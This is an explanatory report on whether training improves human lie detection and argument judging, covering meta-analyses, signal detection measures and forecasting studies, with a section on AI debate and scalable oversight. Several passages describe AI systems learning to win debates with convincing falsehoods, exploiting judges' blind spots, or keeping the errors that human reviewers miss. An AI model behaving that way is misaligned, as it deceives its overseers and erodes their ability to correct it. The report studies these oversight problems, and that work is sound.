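# Whether training and feedback improve lie detection and argument evaluation

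## How judging is measured and how well untrained people do

Lie detection is deciding whether a speaker believes what they are saying, and argument evaluation is deciding whether the reasons someone gives support their conclusion. People do both every day, usually without being able to check the facts. A juror who hears two witnesses contradict each other, for example, cannot go back and watch the event. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) describes how American courts still leave it to jurors to judge whether a witness is lying. The courts tell jurors to consider the witness's demeanour, and they exclude both lie-detecting machines and experts on deception.

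In this report, a judge is anyone who has to decide whether someone is lying or whether an argument is sound, in court or elsewhere. Training for judges might be a lecture on the signs of lying, practice on recorded statements, or a course in logic. To find out whether the training is worthwhile, we need to know how well people judge beforehand and which measure should improve afterwards. The share of lies a judge catches is a poor measure, although it is the obvious one.

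### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on lie detection comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers recruit people, called senders, to make some true statements and some false ones. Other people then watch, hear or read the statements and classify each as a lie or the truth. The researchers know which statements are true, so they can score the answers.

Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, ran a typical lie-detection experiment. They filmed fourteen people, each describing one real bad experience, such as an accident or a crime, and one they had made up. The speakers were acquaintances of the research assistants, so the team could verify the true stories. The recordings averaged about a minute and a half. Each of 246 untrained judges then received four true and four false statements, each from a different speaker, as video, audio or transcript. After each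 statement, the judge rated its credibility from 1 to 10 and then had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive".

Studies normally use equal numbers of lies and truths, so guessing gives an average score of 50%. A judge who believes everyone or no one also scores 50%.

### What untrained judges achieve

Bond and DePaulo combined the results of the English-language studies available to them up to 2005 in a meta-analysis. It covered 206 documents, with 24,483 judges and 6,651 statements. They excluded studies that trained the judges, told them where to direct their attention, or gave them a polygraph or similar aid. The remaining studies provide a fair baseline for measuring the effects of training. In them, people judged strangers on the spot, typically from sixteen statements of under a minute each.

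These judges were right about 54% of the time. The figure is remarkably stable. In the middle half of the samples, average accuracy lay between 50% and 58%, and fewer than one sample in seven exceeded 60%. The best sample reached 73% and the worst 31%, but the extreme results came from studies with few judgments, where luck has more room. As the number of judgments in a study grew, its result closed in on the overall average. Once Bond and DePaulo had removed the variation that comes from sampling different judges, they estimated that true accuracy differed between studies by a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points. (A standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average.)

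The 54% combines judges' accuracy on true statements (truth accuracy), which was about 61%, with their accuracy on lies (lie accuracy), which was only about 48%. The gap arises because untrained people judge more than half of all statements to be true, a tendency psychologists call truth bias. A judge's overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the people they are judging lie. Bond and DePaulo estimate that the same judge would be right roughly 60% of the time if almost nobody lied and about 48% of the time if almost everybody did.

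Researchers disagree about what truth bias is. Bond and DePaulo's explanation is that people picture liars as anxious and tormented, find that few actual liars fit that picture, and are also reluctant to make so serious an accusation. Other theorists describe belief as a default. Street rejects the default view and argues that judges make informed, adaptive decisions in a world where behaviour reveals little. If Street is right, believing most speakers may be sensible, and training people out of it could do harm.

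Accuracy varies a little with the conditions but stays near 50%. Judges are right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. In experiments that varied whether judges had some prior exposure to the speaker, familiarity raised accuracy from about 52% to 56%. Spontaneous lies are slightly easier to catch than prepared ones. Bond and DePaulo wonder whether researchers should accept that people judging in real time without aids cannot detect many lies.

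Newer results give no reason to think people have improved. In an experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, judges correctly classified 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, an average of just under 49%. They rated lies and truths as almost equally credible, and it made no difference whether they watched, listened or read.

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* reports that unaided judges were right 46% of the time, while an algorithm trained on statements of the same kind was right 67% of the time. This result is more encouraging for training, because the statements evidently contained information that people didn't use. But people may not be able to learn to notice what the algorithm picked up, since most individual cues (observable features that might differ between lies and truths) are weak.

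Laboratory studies also leave out the evidence that people usually use to discover lies. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people recalled how they had discovered a lie. Most described physical evidence or information from a third person, often obtained days, weeks or months later, and they rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. The 54% figure therefore applies to people who have to judge a statement immediately, with no other evidence.

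### Separating skill from suspicion

A course that persuades judges to trust nobody will lead them to catch more lies but also to disbelieve more honest people. A similar pattern appears across studies even without training: in Bond and DePaulo's data, studies with higher lie accuracy tended to have lower truth accuracy (a correlation of −.53). The studies differed mostly in how readily people said "lie".

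Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals such as tones, offers a way to separate the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection among its uses, with lies as the signal and truths as the background noise. In the theory, every statement gives the judge an impression of how much it resembles a lie. Lies give a somewhat stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so those from lies and truths overlap like two bell curves with peaks close together. The judge picks a cut-off and answers "lie" whenever the impression exceeds it.

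Two observable rates then describe the judge. The hit rate is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, which is the same thing as lie accuracy. The false alarm rate is the share of true statements that the judge calls lies, or 100% minus truth accuracy. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations: a rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. From these come two measures:

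d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The first, which people read as "d prime", measures discrimination: how far apart lies and truths are in the judge's mind. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell them apart at all. The second, the criterion, measures response bias, the general leaning towards one answer. With hits defined as they are here, a positive c means a leaning towards "truth" and a negative c a leaning towards "lie". (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

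To see why both are necessary, suppose a judge hears 100 lies and 100 true statements and performs about as well as the average untrained person. The judge then takes one of two training courses.

| | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | Percentage correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48% | 39% | 54.5% | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| After course A | 60% | 51% | 54.5% | 0.23 | −0.14 |
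| After course B | 60% | 39% | 60.5% | 0.53 | 0.01 |

Both courses raise accuracy on lies by twelve percentage points. Course A does this by moving the judge's cut-off, without improving the ability to tell lies from truths. The judge catches twelve more liars in every hundred but also mistakes twelve more honest speakers in every hundred for liars. Course B more than doubles d′, which measures the ability to tell lies from truths. An experiment that tested trainees only on lies could not distinguish the two courses. Wixted (2026) remarks in *Signal Detection Theory* that testing only one kind of item is still a surprisingly common mistake in psychological research.

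Percentage correct also mixes skill with bias toward one answer, though how much this matters depends on the case. Wixted compares two people in a memory test who have the same d′ of 2.0 but score 84% and 74% correct, because the second says "yes" too readily. The problem is much smaller when performance is near chance. Across the samples that Bond and DePaulo examined, d′ averaged only .24 and had a correlation of .988 with percentage correct. Percentage correct is therefore a usable guide to discrimination when half the items are lies and performance is poor, but lie accuracy on its own is never a usable guide.

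Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is free of response bias only if both curves have the normal bell shape and the same width, and researchers cannot tell from simple lie-or-truth answers whether they do. d′ is also unreliable when there are few items. Someone who judges four lies can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% on them, and the rates of 0 and 100% have no finite z value, so researchers have to adjust them or pool several judges' answers. One person's d′ from a short test therefore means very little, though an average over a few hundred people is more informative.

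### Effect sizes

Training studies use different tests and scales, so combining their results requires a common unit. The usual one is the effect size d (not to be confused with d′), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, roughly how far individual scores typically lie from their group's average. If trained judges average 58%, untrained judges average 54%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then d is 4 divided by 10, or 0.4. Some reviews report g, which is d with a small correction for studies with few participants.

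Bond and DePaulo judge effect sizes against a survey of 474 lines of research in social psychology, in which a d of .20 counts as small, .40 as medium and .60 as large. These labels compare one research finding with another and don't measure practical use. For example, untrained people get 54% correct. When Bond and DePaulo expressed that same ability as an effect size, comparing how truthful judges found the truths and the lies, they got a d of roughly .40, larger than about 60% of the effects in the survey.

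A training effect can be called "medium" even when accuracy rises by only a few percentage points, partly because the effect size is the gain divided by the standard deviation of scores. According to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), individuals barely differ in their ability to detect deceit. When scores are close together, the standard deviation is small, so a gain of a few points produces a large effect size. Readers therefore also need the percentages to judge how much training would help a court or a police force.

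### Professionals

Police officers, customs officials and trial judges encounter lies at work for years, which is a kind of training. If this exposure were enough to improve lie detection, they should outperform students.

Professionals do not detect lies better than lay people. In nineteen studies where both groups judged the same statements, Bond and DePaulo found an average difference of d = −.025, which slightly favours lay people but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from about −.11 to .06, which is narrow enough to rule out even a small professional advantage by the usual standard. In a looser comparison across all the studies, professionals were slightly ahead, with 54.5% correct against 53.3%, but studies of professionals differ from other studies in further ways, and most of the lead disappears once the analysis adjusts for them.

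Professionals do seem more suspicious than other people. Across the literature, they called 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for everyone else. The effect of professional experience therefore looks more like that of course A than course B in the last table, although studies that had both groups judge the same statements did not find a reliable difference in suspicion either. These findings concern experience, which differs from deliberate training in that a detective who wrongly believes a suspect may never learn of the mistake.

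### Judging arguments

To study argument evaluation, some researchers use multiple-choice logical-reasoning questions like those in law-school admission tests. Each question gives a short passage and asks what the argument assumes or which new fact would weaken it. Other researchers plant errors in a text and count how many a reader finds. Standardised critical-thinking tests, such as the Watson-Glaser appraisal, combine questions on drawing inferences, recognising assumptions and telling strong arguments from weak ones. The score is normally the number of right answers, and reviewers convert differences between taught and untaught groups into d or g, as they do for lie detection.

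Suspicion can also look like skill when people evaluate arguments, because a reader who objects to everything will find every planted error. A fair test includes sound arguments, so the researcher can count an objection to a flawed argument as a hit and an objection to a sound one as a false alarm.

Evaluating an argument is quite different from detecting a lie, however. Suppose an official reasons that speed cameras made the roads safer because accidents fell in the year after the city installed them. The official may be sincere, but the argument is weak because accidents might have been falling anyway. A reader can see this without knowing anything about the official's character. But if a suspect lies about having been at home all evening, there may be nothing wrong with the sentence itself, because it is a fact about the suspect that makes it a lie. A teacher of reasoning can identify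 and explain the faulty step in an argument, and the student can look for the same fault in the next one, whereas a teacher of lie detection can usually offer only features that are somewhat more common in lies.

This gives some reason to expect training to work better for arguments than for lies. But when an argument rests on a premise the judge cannot check, such as the claim that accidents fell, the judge must also decide whether to believe the person making it.

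### AI debate and consultancy

Some plans for supervising advanced AI would put human judges in this mixed position. They are forms of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes one of them, AI debate, in which two AI systems take turns arguing for opposing answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The developers train both systems to win, hoping that the best way to win is to tell the truth, since a capable opponent can point out any flaw in a false case. In the paper's example, one system recommends a holiday in Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this without having known any of it beforehand. To test debate, experimenters use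 questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Consultancy resembles the standard lie-detection experiment, and a trusting judge will accept too many wrong answers. A debate judge has to choose between two sides, and in such forced choices, as Wixted notes, there is no cut-off to set, so percentage correct is a sound measure of discrimination. Both methods depend on how good the judge is, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists whether people can train to become better judges of debate among its questions for experimental psychologists.

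## Three views on whether judges can be trained

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from the low scores of untrained judges. Some hope to find people who judge well, train them further and put them in teams. Timothy Levine, a communication scholar who studies deception, thinks there is little general skill in lie detection to teach. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) look for procedures that give good answers even when the participants judge badly. These views can overlap. Geoffrey Irving, for example, has written in support of both training judges and redesigning the procedure.

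### From superforecasters to superjudges

Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that there is reason to hope judges can be trained. They were writing about AI debate, where the judge's verdicts determine what both systems learn.

A judge who could never have constructed an argument may still notice a contradiction in it or check a fact that a debater points out. Even a biased judge can do well if willing to correct the bias when a debater exposes it. With judges like these, honest arguments tend to win, and systems trained to win debates learn to make them. But if a judge accepts any evidence that fits an existing belief and won't listen to objections, the best strategy is to tell convincing falsehoods, and the systems will learn to do that instead.

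Irving and Askell suspect that debate would correct judges' weaknesses if the judges were above some threshold of ability, and worsen those weaknesses if they were below it. In a 2018 talk, Askell described the threshold as one of "rationality and goodness" and called the idea speculative. They are just as cautious in the published version, where they note that the zone between success and failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If there is a threshold, the value of training depends on where people start. An improvement of a few percentage points could carry judges over it, or could leave them almost as easy to exploit as before.

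Irving and Askell looked to research on forecasting for ways to improve judges. In a large US tournament, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and kept doing so for years. These "superforecasters" succeeded partly by using methods that others could learn, and they did even better in teams. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar programme could "find, train, or assemble" superjudges. To answer the question "Can we train people to be better judges?", they suggested testing practice, peer review, tournaments and argument mapping, which means diagramming how reasons support a conclusion.

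Irving and Askell also pointed out that AI developers have a freedom most psychologists lack. Psychologists usually want to know how people behave in ordinary life, whereas in alignment "our goal is engineering rather than science". Developers can train judges who need it and replace those who still judge badly, provided the selection doesn't introduce a bias of its own. They can also avoid asking about subjects that people judge badly.

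But selection alone may not supply enough judges. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands or tens of thousands of people to make millions of short judgments. A programme of that size could hardly rely on a few dozen exceptional judges, so it would matter whether ordinary recruits improve with training.

### What forecasting training achieved

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiments behind the analogy. A research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored the tournament, and five university groups competed. Mellers and colleagues ran their experiments within their own group's entry, the Good Judgment Project. Over two seasons, starting in September 2011, their volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. All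 the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

In the first season, the researchers randomly assigned people to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes and included comprehension questions. The probability course taught people to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For example, to estimate whether a prime minister will lose office this year, they would first find out how often prime ministers lose office in a year. The course also recommended averaging the estimates of models, polls and expert panels, and it warned against overconfidence and other common errors. The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and keep the probabilities of competing outcomes from adding up to more than 100%.

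The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

These are the average scores in the second season, grouped by when people made their forecasts. They cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

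| Second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved the scores of people who worked alone by 0.02 to 0.04, a modest but reliable gain. The project continued for two more seasons with revised courses, each designed to take an hour or less. Among people who worked alone and answered more than thirty questions, probability training improved scores by 10% and 12% in the first two seasons (effect sizes of roughly 0.5 and 0.6) and by 6% and 7% in the next two (roughly 0.3 in both).

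The training also seems to have improved skill rather than just making people more cautious. Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score into parts. One part, calibration, measures whether events that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Another, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and is the nearest equivalent of discrimination in lie detection. Training improved calibration and resolution in both seasons.

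It is less clear which part of the training improved the forecasts. No group took a placebo course of useless advice, so the comparison with untrained people includes any benefit of simply taking a course. The best available check is the comparison with scenario training, a course of the same length with different content. Across the whole first season, people given probability training did slightly better than those given scenario training, but among people who worked alone and answered more than thirty questions, the two groups did equally well. In the fourth season, trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, and those who cited reference classes made more accurate forecasts. This suggests that the advice about reference classes was useful, although forecasters may have chosen that label on questions where a good reference class was easy to find.

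The claim that the effect lasted should also be qualified. Irving and Askell cite the training as still helping one to two years later. Mellers and colleagues call it remarkable that 45 minutes of training helped across two seasons of eight to ten months each. However, they gave the training at the start of the forecasting year, and people could reread the material at any time. The experiment therefore shows that a short course can help for a whole season when people can return to it, but not that they would remember a single lesson for two years.

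Teamwork helped more than training. In the second season, untrained people in teams beat trained people working alone at every stage of a question, and training added little to teams' performance. This comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of teaching and teamwork, because team members had also been taught how to explain their forecasts and criticise one another's constructively. Even so, some of the evidence for superjudges supports changing how people work together.

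### Whether there is talent to select

The superforecasters were the 60 best performers of the first season, roughly the top 2%, and the researchers placed them in five elite teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that, two years in a row, they did not fall back towards the average, which they should have done if luck had produced their scores. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) followed 743 forecasters from the tournament and found that their skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy.

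The elite teams' results don't measure talent alone, because their members knew they had been singled out and worked much harder than other people. They averaged 7.8 predictions per question, while members of ordinary teams averaged 1.6. Mellers and colleagues compare the effect of pooling the best performers to a "steroid injection", but the researchers did have good forecasters to pool.

There may be no people who are exceptionally good at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo found in 2008 that people hardly differ in this ability. Some judges do get high scores, but chance alone would produce some high scores. If 1,000 people each judge sixteen statements, with a 54% chance of being right about each one, about 23 of them will get thirteen or more correct, a score of at least 81%. A researcher could call this top 2% super lie detectors, but they would average 54% on the next sixteen statements.

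The finding that people barely differ at detecting lies is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to select good lie detectors. It is a weaker argument against training, because the people in these studies were untrained. Reading scores would also barely differ in a country where nobody had learned to read, but we couldn't conclude from this that schools wouldn't work. The finding also doesn't settle how much people differ at judging arguments. Irving and Askell distinguish judging ability from knowledge of a subject. They accept that expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, but think the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over.

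Forecasting teachers also had a general method to teach, because a forecaster can look for a reference class on nearly any question about elections, wars or treaties. To teach lie detection in the same way, a teacher would need a method that works on nearly any speaker.

### Levine's case against teaching the signs of lying

Many courses in lie detection teach cues, and *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) describes the reasoning behind them. In this account, lying puts people in a different state of mind from telling the truth, because they may feel afraid or guilty, or have to think harder. This changes their behaviour in ways others can observe, so an observer who knows what to look for should be able to detect lies, at least more often than chance.

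Levine objects that the observable differences between liars and truth-tellers are tiny and inconsistent. The difference in eye contact was d = 0.01 across 32 studies, and the difference in smiling was zero across 27. One of the best-supported cues is that liars give fewer details, and that difference was d = 0.30 across 24 studies. In *Cues and Cue Theories*, Levine compares a difference of this size to two students scoring 73% and 76% on a class test, from which few teachers would conclude that the second student knows more.

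Even if lies contain fewer details than truths on average, it is hard to use that difference to judge a single statement. A judge would have to decide how few details indicate a lie, but the amount of detail also depends on how long ago the event happened, how closely the speaker paid attention and how good the speaker's memory is. Levine mentions that he has no visual memory, so he isn't necessarily lying when he can't describe what something looked like.

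Oddly, individual experiments often find strong cues. Levine cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond, which examined how well all the cues measured in a study, taken together, separated lies from truths. On average, the combined cues classified about 68% of statements correctly. The strongest single cue in an average study had an effect size of about 0.95, far larger than the long-run average for any frequently studied cue.

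Levine argues that the cues are real but vary from person to person. One person may speak faster when lying and another more slowly, so the differences can be large for individuals but average close to zero over many people. He cites his own experiment, in which several cues that earlier research had linked to lies were instead linked to truths. On this account, a cue's usefulness is "idiosyncratic to a specific message by an individual communicator".

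Part of the explanation may be overfitting, which would inflate the 68%. If a researcher measures ten cues in a hundred interviews and lets a computer find the best way to combine them, the resulting formula will partly fit chance patterns in those interviews. Levine complains that researchers seldom test their formulas on new recordings. But for training, it makes little difference whether a cue was a chance pattern or a genuine habit of one speaker, because learning it won't help a judge with the next speaker in either case. The lie-detecting algorithm that beat unaided judges isn't a clear counterexample, because it had learned from statements of the same kind as those it judged.

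If Levine is right, cue training should help when the teacher already knows which cues occur in the test recordings, and should do little otherwise. He still recommends paying attention to what people say, to the context, and to evidence that could confirm or contradict their statements, so his claim is narrower than saying that nobody can learn to detect lies. His argument also has less force against teaching people to evaluate arguments, because an error such as mistaking a coincidence for a cause doesn't change with the person making it.

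Supporters of superjudges share some of his distrust of cues. Irving and Askell want debate experiments to exclude "tells", such as tone of voice or the time a person needs to make up a lie, because an AI system may not have them. They saw this problem in an informal game where two people described a hidden picture to a judge and one of them lied. The judge could spoil the game by asking each player to spend fifteen seconds naming as many details as possible, since the honest player could do it easily and the liar might struggle. Learning that trick would make a judge better at the game but not at judging AI systems.

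### Changing the procedure instead of the judge

Irving and Askell's early trials also gave them a reason to consider factors other than the judge. In a debate between two experts on theoretical computer science, a lay judge in the room misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In the next debate they let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge, including those who only read the transcript, identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell offer these debates as illustrations, not data. Still, a chance to ask a question might have helped the first judge more than a course in reasoning, which probably wouldn't have cleared up the misunderstanding.

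*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from UK AISI, applies this approach to human supervision of AI in general. It assumes that the people who rate an AI system's work have limited attention, biases, gaps in their reasoning and moral blind spots, and that the system has more information about the task than they do. It calls the resulting challenge a "mechanism design problem", after the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which a group of self-interested or poorly informed people will still reach a good result.

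Many of the agenda's questions are about such rules. Developers might give more weight to ratings people feel confident about, combine the ratings of several people, or let raters talk before they decide. They might let raters question the system or give them weaker AI assistants. They might have one copy of a system look for flaws in the arguments of another, which is a form of debate.

How much these changes help depends on the kind of error. Combining judgments is good at removing random errors, because different people's mistakes cancel out, but it doesn't remove systematic errors, which push everyone in the same direction. A typical untrained judge correctly identifies 61% of truths and 48% of lies. If 101 such judges voted and made their mistakes independently, the majority would correctly identify 99% of the truths but only 34% of the lies, so voting would strengthen their truth bias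 along with their skill. Real panels would gain less on the truths, because people tend to find the same speakers believable and so make the same mistakes.

Theorists of debate have also sketched a procedure that tolerates some systematic errors. Suppose a debate breaks a hard question into many small ones, people have to answer only the small ones, and they are wrong about at most 1% of them, but nobody knows which. The debater attacking a claim may then overrule the human answers to any 1% of the small questions. If the other debater can still defend the claim, it doesn't depend on a few answers that might be wrong.

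It's unclear which questions the 1% refers to. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but wrong much more often about the strange questions that debaters steer them towards in order to win. The 1% is also hard to check, because nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions developers would want to use debate for.

Training is still relevant. The design choices in the error-tolerant procedure include how to train the judges, when to consult them and whether to allow counterarguments. UK AISI lists no project specifically on training raters, but it does ask whether people can learn how much time to spend on each judgment. This isn't obvious, because a rater should decide quickly both when a choice is very easy and when it is so hard that more thought won't help. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues propose research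 on ways to amplify human judgments so that they stay reliable when AI systems know more than their supervisors. They count biased judgment and limited expertise among the main obstacles, and better teaching could conceivably reduce both.

The strongest reason not to rely only on training judges is that AI systems can adapt to them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving (2026), discuss plans to have AI systems do AI safety research while people review the results. They worry that training a system to win human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. The system may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested.

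The same reasoning applies to a trained judge. If a course teaches judges to recognise a particular fallacy, a system that learns from their verdicts will stop using that fallacy but keep using those the course left out. The judges' score on a fixed test would then overstate how much the course had improved supervision.

Better procedures face this pressure too, because they still rest on people's judgments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight as well. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods, including debate, can deal with evidence whose errors are related. Ten studies that share a false assumption may look like ten separate reasons to believe a conclusion, so a judge could correctly approve each study and still be badly wrong about the conclusion.

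### Where the views disagree

The first disagreement is about how much training can achieve. Irving and Askell need training to improve judges enough to reach a threshold that nobody has located. Levine expects cue training to add very little. When designing a procedure, it is useful to compare training with other ways of spending the same money, because an hour of training may be worth less than an hour of discussion or than paying for more judges.

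The views also differ on what a higher score would mean. Forecasting training improved people's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, whereas Levine thinks cue training mostly makes judges more suspicious. A procedure could correct for judges' general leaning towards "lie" or "truth" by adjusting how it counts their answers, but it couldn't supply an ability to tell lies from truths if none of the judges had it.

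It is also unclear what people learn from finding out whether they were right. All the forecasters, trained and untrained, saw their scores, but those who had taken part in an earlier season did not do significantly better than newcomers. If the signs of lying differ from speaker to speaker, telling judges which answers were correct might teach them little beyond one speaker's habits. Explaining why an argument fails could teach them something they can apply to other arguments.

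The hardest test of training is whether the improvement holds up on new material and against an opponent who adapts to it. Forecasters faced new questions every season, so their training did carry over to events that the course had not covered, but no one was trying to fool them. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with past cases, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, and the trained teams ended up with a worse score on that question than untrained people working alone. Bad luck like this evens out over many questions, but a judge's errors wouldn't even out against an AI debater that had learned which arguments trained judges accept.

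## How much lie-detection training raises accuracy on average

In most experiments on lie-detection training, researchers teach one group of judges something, usually a list of cues, and leave another group untaught. Both groups then judge the same lies and truths, and the difference between their average scores is the effect of the training. Three meta-analyses of these experiments all found that training helps. The largest implies a gain of about four percentage points, which would take a typical judge from 54% correct to 58%.

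### Three meta-analyses

Frank and Feeley published the first meta-analysis in 2003. They combined 20 comparisons from 11 published studies and found an average effect of d = 0.41. Levine reports that the untrained judges in these studies were right 54% of the time and the trained judges 58%. Driskell's 2012 meta-analysis covered 30 comparisons from 16 published studies, with 2,847 trainees, and found a higher average effect of d = 0.50.

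In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) searched more widely and found 30 studies, eight of them unpublished, that compared a trained group with an untrained one. Across the 3,614 participants, the average effect was only g = 0.33.

One of the two main reasons Hauch and colleagues give for the higher earlier averages is the way reviewers counted control groups. Many studies test several courses against a single untrained group, and if that group happens to score badly, every course in the study looks good. The earlier reviewers treated each comparison as if it had its own control group, so a study of three courses counted three times. Hauch and colleagues averaged the courses within each study before combining the studies.

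Repeated counting makes an average look more precise than it is, but doesn't necessarily make it too high. When Driskell merged the comparisons within each study as a check, the effect was 0.54, slightly above the original figure. Repeated counting therefore probably explains little of the gap.

The other reason, missing studies, explains much more. Hauch and colleagues found 13 suitable studies that Driskell had not included, with an average effect of 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Combining 16 studies that average 0.50 with 13 that average 0.08 gives an overall average of about 0.31, very close to what Hauch and colleagues found.

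Their own figure may still be too high, because researchers are more likely to write up a course that worked, and journals are more likely to accept the paper. The average effect was 0.37 in the published studies and 0.20 in the unpublished ones. A standard statistical correction for missing studies lowered the overall average only slightly, to 0.31.

The correction may be too small. Four of the eight unpublished studies appear to have come from the research group of Siegfried Sporer, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, and that group's studies averaged 0.57. For all eight to average 0.20, the other four must have averaged slightly below zero. Four studies are too few to settle the question, but results like these often go unpublished, and nobody knows how many others there are.

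### From effect sizes to percentage points

To turn g = 0.33 into percentage points, we need to know the standard deviation of judges' scores.

In the studies that Hauch and colleagues combined, people judged about 20 statements on average. Suppose that all judges are equally able and have roughly a 50% chance of being right about each statement. Their scores will still differ through luck, with a standard deviation of

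100 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 11.2 percentage points.

The training effect is then 0.33 × 11.2, or about 3.7 percentage points. Levine describes a gain of this size as getting 12 out of 20 answers right instead of 11.

The calculation assumes that luck accounts for nearly all the variation between judges, and the data support this. Levine et al. (2022) analysed an experiment in which 50 people each made almost 400 judgments. Their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck alone would have produced 2.5. In shorter tests, the variation is also about as large as luck alone would produce. In *Veracity judgement, not accuracy* (Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues, 2020), people took two tests of 20 videos each, and the standard deviations of their scores were 12.5 and 10.1 points.

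The effect size (g) depends on the length of the test. Scores vary less by chance on a longer test, so the same gain in accuracy produces a larger g.

| Statements each person judges | Standard deviation from luck alone | Gain that g = 0.33 represents | g that a 3.7-point gain produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 5.2 points | 0.23 |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 3.7 points | 0.33 |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 2.3 points | 0.52 |
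| 100 | 5.0 points | 1.7 points | 0.74 |

Hauch and colleagues call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By these labels, a course that adds 3.7 percentage points to accuracy would have a small effect in a test of 10 statements and a nearly large one in a test of 100, although a police force would gain the same from it in both cases. Some of the disagreement between training studies could therefore be due to differences in test length alone. Averaging the gains in percentage points would avoid this problem.

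Longer tests also reduce the number of people an experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-point gain, researchers need about 145 people in each group if everyone judges 20 statements, but about 30 if everyone judges 100. Few training experiments are large enough by this standard.

### How much the studies disagree

The effects averaged 0.33 but ranged from −0.67 to 1.42. Trained judges did better than untrained ones in 20 of the 30 studies and worse in the other 10. I², the share of the variation between results that can't be explained by the chance selection of participants, was about 80%. Hauch and colleagues consider 75% large.

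The reported margin of error puts the average effect between 0.26 and 0.40, or roughly three to four and a half points. The method behind that range assumes that every study measures the same underlying effect, but an I² of 80% is strong evidence that they don't. A method without this assumption reportedly led to comparable conclusions. Even so, the range describes an average over past courses, and a police force buying a new course could easily get a result outside it.

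Even the same course can produce opposite results. The Reid Technique is an interviewing and interrogation method popular with American police. In an experiment by Kassin and Fong that used interviews about staged crimes, people trained in the technique did considerably worse than untrained people (g = −0.67). In a later experiment by Blair that used interviews with suspects in actual thefts, trained people did far better than untrained people (g = 1.26). The results might differ because of the interviews or because different kinds of people took part.

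Most of the 30 studies tested people only after the training, so their comparisons depend on the two groups having been equally good beforehand. Six further studies tested both groups before and after, which is a stronger design because it shows how much each group changed. The average advantage for trained people was smaller in these six, at about 0.2, and individual results ranged from −1.11 to 1.16. Hauch and colleagues calculated this effect size differently, so it isn't strictly comparable with 0.33, but it gives no reason to think that better designs would show larger gains.

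### Which courses did better

Hauch and colleagues looked for features of the courses and experiments that went with larger or smaller effects. These were the main differences.

| Feature | Average effect (g) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Taught verbal content cues | 0.65 | 7 |
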